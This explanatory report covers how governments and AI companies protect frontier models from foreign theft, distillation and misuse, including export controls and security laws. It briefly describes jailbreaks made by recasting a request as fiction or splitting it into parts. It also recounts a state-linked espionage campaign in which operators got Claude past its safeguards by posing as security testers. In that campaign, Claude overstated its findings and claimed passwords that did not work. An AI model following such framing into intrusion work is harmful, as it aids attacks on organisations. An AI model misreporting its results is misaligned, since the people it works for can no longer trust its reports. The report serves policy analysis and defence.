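# How governments work directly with AI companies to keep frontier technology from foreign acquisition and misuse

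## What is being protected, and what is direct engagement?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Private companies build these models, most of the leading ones in the United States. Governments want to keep foreign states and companies from stealing, copying, buying or misusing them. They do this partly through laws that apply to everyone and partly through direct engagement, which means dealing with particular companies through briefings, help, agreements or orders.

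Governments work directly with AI companies partly because they know less about AI than they did about earlier strategic technologies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in 2025 that the US government was directly involved in funding and developing those technologies, whereas private firms hold critical information about frontier AI. The firms also hold the server logs where an attack on them would probably appear first.

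Cyber security is the clearest reason to treat the models as strategic. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), can detect highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By June, Anthropic's own count of the flaws was in the thousands.

The second example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency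 (CISA) had judged in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that outside experts were even less alarmed and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Even if these cautious assessments are right, models that the public could not use had produced results that would interest any codebreaking agency, and two private firms had decided when to tell the government.

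### Four things worth taking

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful answers, which takes enormous amounts of computing and money for a frontier model, but the finished weights can be copied with a file transfer. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further. CSET warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen models to its own ends. The developer's filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy, and further training can remove much of the model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

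Training methods and other trade secrets are the knowledge of how to make such a model, including the code, the choice of data and the failed experiments. Much of this is in documents and in people's heads, so a major concern is the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals or sabotages what they can reach. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two cases. A court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The conviction is firmer evidence of foreign acquisition, because the second case rests on allegations and Mint mentions no foreign buyer in it. Both cases show how much an insider could steal without taking the model's weights.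 Plans and the names of partners are also valuable.

Companies also have unreleased models that they test and use internally. Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that theft of these models matters most, because they represent the actual frontier, while public attention goes to products such as ChatGPT. The cryptographic findings support their argument. A rival can study a released model by paying for it, but not an internal one, and the internal model may already have produced discoveries that are themselves worth stealing. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises that possibility for any new code-breaking algorithms the companies find.

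The fourth thing is access to a running model. An ordinary customer sends a request over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the developer's computers send back an answer. The customer never receives the weights but can use the model's capability for as long as the developer keeps the account open.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a company's model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. The service sets up a front company and buys a subscription. If the developer notices the odd pattern of requests, it can close the account. The service keeps the answers it has already collected but gets no more. If the service copies the weights instead, it can run the model in a data centre abroad, where the developer can't see the requests or shut the copy down.

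Stolen training methods are just as hard to recover, but they take longer to become useful because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled staff to turn them into a model. They also become outdated as the field advances. An unreleased model has no customer accounts to close, so protecting it depends on limiting how many employees, contractors and outside testers can access it and how much outsiders know about it.

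Nearly all the useful work of protecting weights comes before a theft. This work is hard because a popular model has to run on machines that answer requests from millions of strangers. CSET thought that even developing the option to secure some weights against state attackers could take years. RAND, a US research organisation, grades such protection on a five-level scale. A developer can keep improving its defences against misuse of access after release, but it cannot update a stolen copy in the same way. For example, OpenAI tries to stop users from extracting its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps towards an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger defences. These figures come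 from OpenAI's internal test of its own product, and real attackers may do better.

### Acquisition and misuse

Acquisition means that a foreign actor obtains the capability, or a usable part of it. Misuse means that someone uses a model, whoever owns it, to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or helping to build a biological weapon.

Foreign actors can acquire AI technology most obviously by stealing it, but also by buying access or investing in the company that develops it. They may buy access openly or through an intermediary who hides the real customer. A foreign fund that buys a large stake in a young AI company may gain a board seat and see its technical plans, while a buyer of the whole company gains everything it owns.

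The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might put a million questions to a large model and train a small one on the answers. The student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour without receiving its weights, but the imitation is less complete in areas the questions barely covered. Companies routinely distil their own models, and this is uncontroversial.

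The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model at scale, against the provider's terms. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but call these campaigns malicious because of their scale, their breach of the terms of use, and the resale services the companies allegedly used to get round a ban on users in their region. None of this requires breaking into a computer, so "theft" is an awkward word for distillation.

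Misuse often begins with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A criminal who asks a public model for help with an intrusion and is refused may rewrite the request as a scene in a novel, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, until the model complies. He hasn't acquired the model in the sense above, and the developer can still find him in its logs and block his access.

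Different parts of the state deal with acquisition and misuse. Criminal law works against hackers the police can reach, while export controls, investment review and counter-intelligence deal with foreign governments that want the capability for themselves. But acquisition can lead to misuse. OpenAI gives the example of an adversary who distils a model's cyber skills into a student model without comparable safeguards, then uses the student for attacks that the original would have refused to assist. Filtering out dangerous requests may not prevent this, because a student trained on many benign answers about coding and defence may still learn skills useful for attacks, as OpenAI also warns.

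### Four ways a state can act

A government that wants to prevent any of this can write a rule for everyone, give an order to one firm, cooperate with willing firms, or attach conditions to something a firm wants.

| Way of acting | How it works | Example | Can the company refuse? | Direct engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | A law or regulation binds everyone who does a certain thing | Export control: a licence before sending listed technology abroad | No | No |
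| Order to a named company | Officials use an existing legal power on one firm | An "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that firm alone | Only by contesting the order | Yes |
| Voluntary cooperation | Government and company exchange information, help or access | A company lets officials test a model before release | Yes | Yes |
| Condition | The company accepts terms in return for a contract, money or approval | A foreign investor may buy shares if it stays out of technical matters | Yes, if it gives up the deal | Yes |

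Orders, such as the US government's 2026 order to Anthropic, are the most forceful of the three forms of direct engagement. Conditions are less overt. For example, a defence ministry can put security requirements into a purchase contract, and the supplier will meet them to keep the customer.

The most developed American form of voluntary cooperation is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order directs agencies to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and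 can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. Under the final text, this section of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

Governments can also help companies. CSET listed threat intelligence and agencies' experience in running highly secure facilities as examples. As a current example of testing with government expertise, it noted that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

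### The US bodies that recur

- The Department of Commerce oversees much of the trade in civilian technology, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models with their developers.
- The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks; its director decides which models are "covered".
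- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and works with the operators of power, water and other critical services.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, trade-secret theft and computer crime.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president, and had a part in setting up the classified evaluations, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains.

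On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar. The centre is small for its task. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its funding in November at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain standing and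 perhaps money.

### Why the borders blur

The June order is voluntary on its face, but the subtitle of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". The law firm notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final determination, where one might expect a civilian body to do so. A developer that declines to take part still faces the same government as a customer, a licensing authority and a source of warnings about attacks, which very likely affects its decision. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much pressure there is in practice. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

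Voluntary advice can also have legal consequences. In October 2026, NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary. But CSET noted that government-backed best practices can help determine what counts as "reasonable care" in a lawsuit. A company that ignored the practices might have to justify that in court, even though no statute required it to follow them.

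Governments can also move deliberately from cooperation to compulsion. In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays press accounts of its charter, which includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would be a general rule, but each report would come from an individual company and could lead to new direct engagement with it.

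## How do foreign actors obtain or misuse frontier AI?

The public knows less about hacking than about insider theft, distillation or misuse. Courts have examined one insider's theft of AI secrets in detail. Nearly all the evidence on distillation and misuse comes from the companies whose models the foreign actors used, and from government statements that rely partly on information from those companies.

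### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who joined the company in 2019, was convicted of economic espionage in January 2026. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights. A rival could not have used these documents to run a Google model, but could have used them to build the machines for training its own.

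While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting the company in China, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

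The San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of such evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling depended on what Ding knew or intended when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, perhaps the clearest link to the Chinese state in the department's account, came only in late 2023.

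On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

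The case is strong evidence that one employee could keep removing valuable AI secrets for about a year, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government was behind him. The US government has nevertheless continued to treat the matter as foreign acquisition. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, as the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

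### Hacking, and whether a state has stolen weights

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The closest well-documented case is a much smaller intrusion at OpenAI, which the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

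The public therefore learned of the intrusion from the press, more than a year late, so the lack of a confirmed theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft. If it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that learns of a theft through its own spying may not want to reveal how it knows.

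Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to collect answers from American models, which would make little sense if they already had the models' weights. This is indirect evidence that these companies have not received stolen weights, although an intelligence service could have stolen a model without sharing it.

Model weights have leaked without any state's help. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on a public forum, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. Meta later published the weights of newer models itself, so the leak did the company limited damage.

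### How outputs become training data

Suppose a company uses distillation to make its student model better at fixing software bugs. It collects the teacher's answers to a hundred thousand bug-fixing tasks, runs the resulting programs and discards the answers that didn't fix the bug. It then trains the student on the remaining tasks and answers.

During fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. It aims to reduce the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the task, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to the correct next token. In textbook distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave each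 alternative token. An API customer normally gets only the finished text, so each answer teaches the student less.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn a method as well as a result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The student then benefits from the teacher's judgement without copying its answers. A company can also ask the teacher to write the practice tasks.

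### Anthropic's count

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
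| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Of the three firms, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the firms went through resellers who hid the real customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones.

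Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is good evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers, because Anthropic cannot see a competitor's training runs. The evidence that the answers were used for training is most persuasive for MiniMax. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

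The post gives totals and methods but no logs that an outsider could check, and Anthropic is accusing its competitors. But other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

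It is hard to say how much 16 million exchanges would help a developer. At an assumed thousand tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. The main stage of training for DeepSeek's V3 model used 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many, according to the company's technical report. But a developer would use distilled answers mostly in the later stages, which need far fewer examples. DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1, describes one such stage with about 800,000 examples. By that standard, even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could make a difference.

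The traffic seems to have grown since. A later Anthropic report, summarised in 24tv.ua's *Афера десятиліття*, attributes more than 23 million requests between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, through 5,380 fake accounts, and more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. According to the Ukrainian news site, both companies were passing their own customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. Some of the requests may therefore have served only to answer a customer, so the numbers are not directly comparable with February's, although the companies could have kept the answers for training too. The DeepSeek figure also does not show how the company built R1 a year and a half earlier.

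### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly backed these complaints, repeating a charge the White House had made in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered. They accused six companies, including the three Anthropic had named, of targeting OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude. According to the agencies, the campaigns date back to at least late 2024 and involved millions of requests and "billions of tokens". The agencies also went further than Anthropic by maintaining that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models rather than a supplement.

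The agencies ask American developers to do three things:

- detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new subscription that reaches its maximum usage at once;
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data;
- share intelligence, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them.

Altering answers is the most contentious of these. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider could reduce reasoning depth or quietly switch the customer to a weaker model, though the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. A large company with a legitimate need for millions of answers can look much like a distiller. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's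 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that, now that the advice is public, such customers may reasonably wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for.

SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. The agencies infer only that it was probably aware of them. Some of their evidence is also not independent of the companies. For example, MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours appears in both the advisory and Anthropic's February post.

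### Do the dates fit?

The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not yet exist when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, which could explain much of the list.

| American model on the list | Release | Next DeepSeek version in the V3 or R1 series |
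|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

If "V3" means the whole series up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list for some version of it. The list still doesn't fit the period the agencies give, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. That is also too late for them to have been used for the updated R1 of May 2025. Some of the names are inexact too, such as "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never released. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

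Most likely, the agencies combined records from a longer period and filed them under two familiar names. That would not weaken the charge that DeepSeek queried these models, but the list offers very little support for the more important claim that distillation produced the original R1, because only two of the models named, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were clearly available in time. OpenAI's statement in early 2025 is better public evidence for that period. The company said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*, 2026).

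The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so a developer can train on its outputs without using false accounts or breaching regional limits. The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, on 9 June 2026, and American officials were already discussing K3 on 21 July. Six weeks would be enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but probably not for most of K3's development.

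### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

China has rejected the distillation claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the claims to contain China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). When *Nature* published their paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that the model had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text.

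Independent specialists are also divided. In July, after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable, researchers objected that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies later answered part of this objection by naming, in their advisory, the American models that Moonshot had allegedly used, but they did not publish the underlying data.

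Fedasiuk (2026) argues against the government's view in more detail in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He accepts that distillation helped Chinese laboratories get reasoning started in their models. But he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on large groups of cooperating agents as the company's own. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it. He objects to the systematic fraud that companies use to gain access, and would punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

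Just Security disagrees with Fedasiuk, who could still accept its claim that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic makes a slightly stronger claim, that the advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The agencies' "critical core" claim is the hardest to defend on the public evidence. Many requests show that a company wanted the answers, but not how much the answers helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do this.

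How Chinese laboratories made their progress also matters for export controls on chips. If they caught up through clever engineering on limited hardware, the controls look less effective. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that some of the progress came from distilling other companies' models, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret the evidence, as well as holding some of the best of it.

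American companies also distill their rivals' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI statement cited by Engadget. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own. It also describes how developers can buy records of conversations that other people have had with American models through legitimate accounts. Providers can hardly block this practice, because the conversations come from real customers and may not look unusual.

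### Espionage with a rented model

A foreign actor may not need to copy a model to use it in an operation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which carries out a series of steps with software tools. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

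Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it. Between those points, Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its likely value. The operators got past Claude's safeguards largely by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

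Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results. The share of work automated therefore does not measure how much more the group achieved than it would have with ordinary hacking tools.

Because the group was a customer, Anthropic could examine its requests to Claude, which are unusually direct evidence of how an espionage operation worked. Anthropic also closed the group's accounts over about ten days as it mapped the campaign. Still, the evidence is one company's account of its own product. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders search for the same intruders. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected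 version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

In 2026, Chinese companies passed customers' questions on to Claude. Unlike GTG-1002, these customers did not know which model they were using. According to 24tv.ua's account of Anthropic's report, one user linked to the Chinese military uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked for an analysis of one person's suspicious behaviour, and a Russian military network operator sent working access keys for a defence ministry database through DeepSeek. If these details are right, the regional ban did not keep foreign military users from reaching Claude, and those users unknowingly gave their own secrets to an American company.

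## What do existing laws cover, and what do they miss?

American law controls AI chips much more closely than the models that run on them. A Chinese company may need a licence to buy a chip but not to buy answers from a model running on the same chip. Other laws require developers to secure their models or let the government punish foreign people and companies that copy them, but these laws have gaps too.

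### How export control works

An American company that wants to sell technology abroad first checks whether it is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge. The list classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. The company then looks at the destination, the buyer and the intended use, which together determine whether it needs a licence. If so, it applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A company that ships without a required licence risks fines, and its staff risk prison.

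Before November 2026, a seller of advanced chips needed a licence to export them to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also needed one to export them anywhere else if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country, so a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. But officials can still approve sales to Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped by then.

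Technology can also count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a control on model weights could require licences for their own staff unless it made an exception.

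Export controls suit chips because few companies can make them and large shipments are hard to hide. Model weights are harder to control because they are files, which are easy to copy and send. Export controls also work mainly by requiring a licence from those who have a technology and want to send it abroad, which does not stop thieves. A rule on weights could stop a developer from placing its model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, but would do little to keep a hacker out of a data centre at home.

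Export controls fit online access even less well. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). By the same reasoning, letting a customer query a model would not export the model, because the customer receives only the answer. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used export powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the first such use against frontier models according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone until the government relented.

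### The control on model weights that never took hold

The United States has put model weights on its export control list once, in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created a new entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt because export rules generally do not cover published information.

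The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies mostly had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed 4E091 only 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because BIS never enforced the control, we can learn very little from its history about whether licensing weights would work.

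Weights therefore currently have no entry of their own. A developer would still need a licence to send them to an embargoed country or to a company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Congress has not settled whether this is enough. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks, who sits on a committee that oversees export controls, asked officials to consider how the country could protect weights from theft by China, Insurance Journal reports.

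The rule that repealed 4E091 also tightened control over rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies, or companies from other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

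TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Chips needed to reach the threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar processing power, so a cluster of that size abroad would be well over the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving restricted customers.

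It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. This uncertainty may soon matter less. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts remote access to chips, to the annual defence bill.

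The new rule places no general control on models. An American developer that gives a Chinese customer access to its model from a data centre in Virginia exports no chips. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the developer serves that customer from a data centre abroad, because the rule also covers indirect access to computing power. WilmerHale thinks exporters will have to look into data centre customers who may be providing AI models to restricted companies.

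### What developers must do to protect their models

Keeping thieves out depends on the developer's own security. The European Union, California and New York now regulate this directly.

| Law | Security duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Give the most capable general-purpose models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, adequate cyber security | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
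| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services overseeing developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

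The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements another way. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory decides which attackers it intends to resist and chooses its defences accordingly. It must consider insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers it expects. Foreign intelligence services fall only into the last group, so how well a company protects against them depends partly on its own view of the threat. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

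The Commission has been able to fine developers under these provisions only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret "adequate". The Act applies to companies through the models they place on the European market, so it is less certain to cover models that are never released. Covino and Delaney think those models most need protection.

California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from being modified or transferred by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model that customers already use through an API. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. It can be penalised if it does less than the plan promises. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million,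 for whom a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The risk of embarrassment may deter them more than the penalty, since customers and investors can also read the plan.

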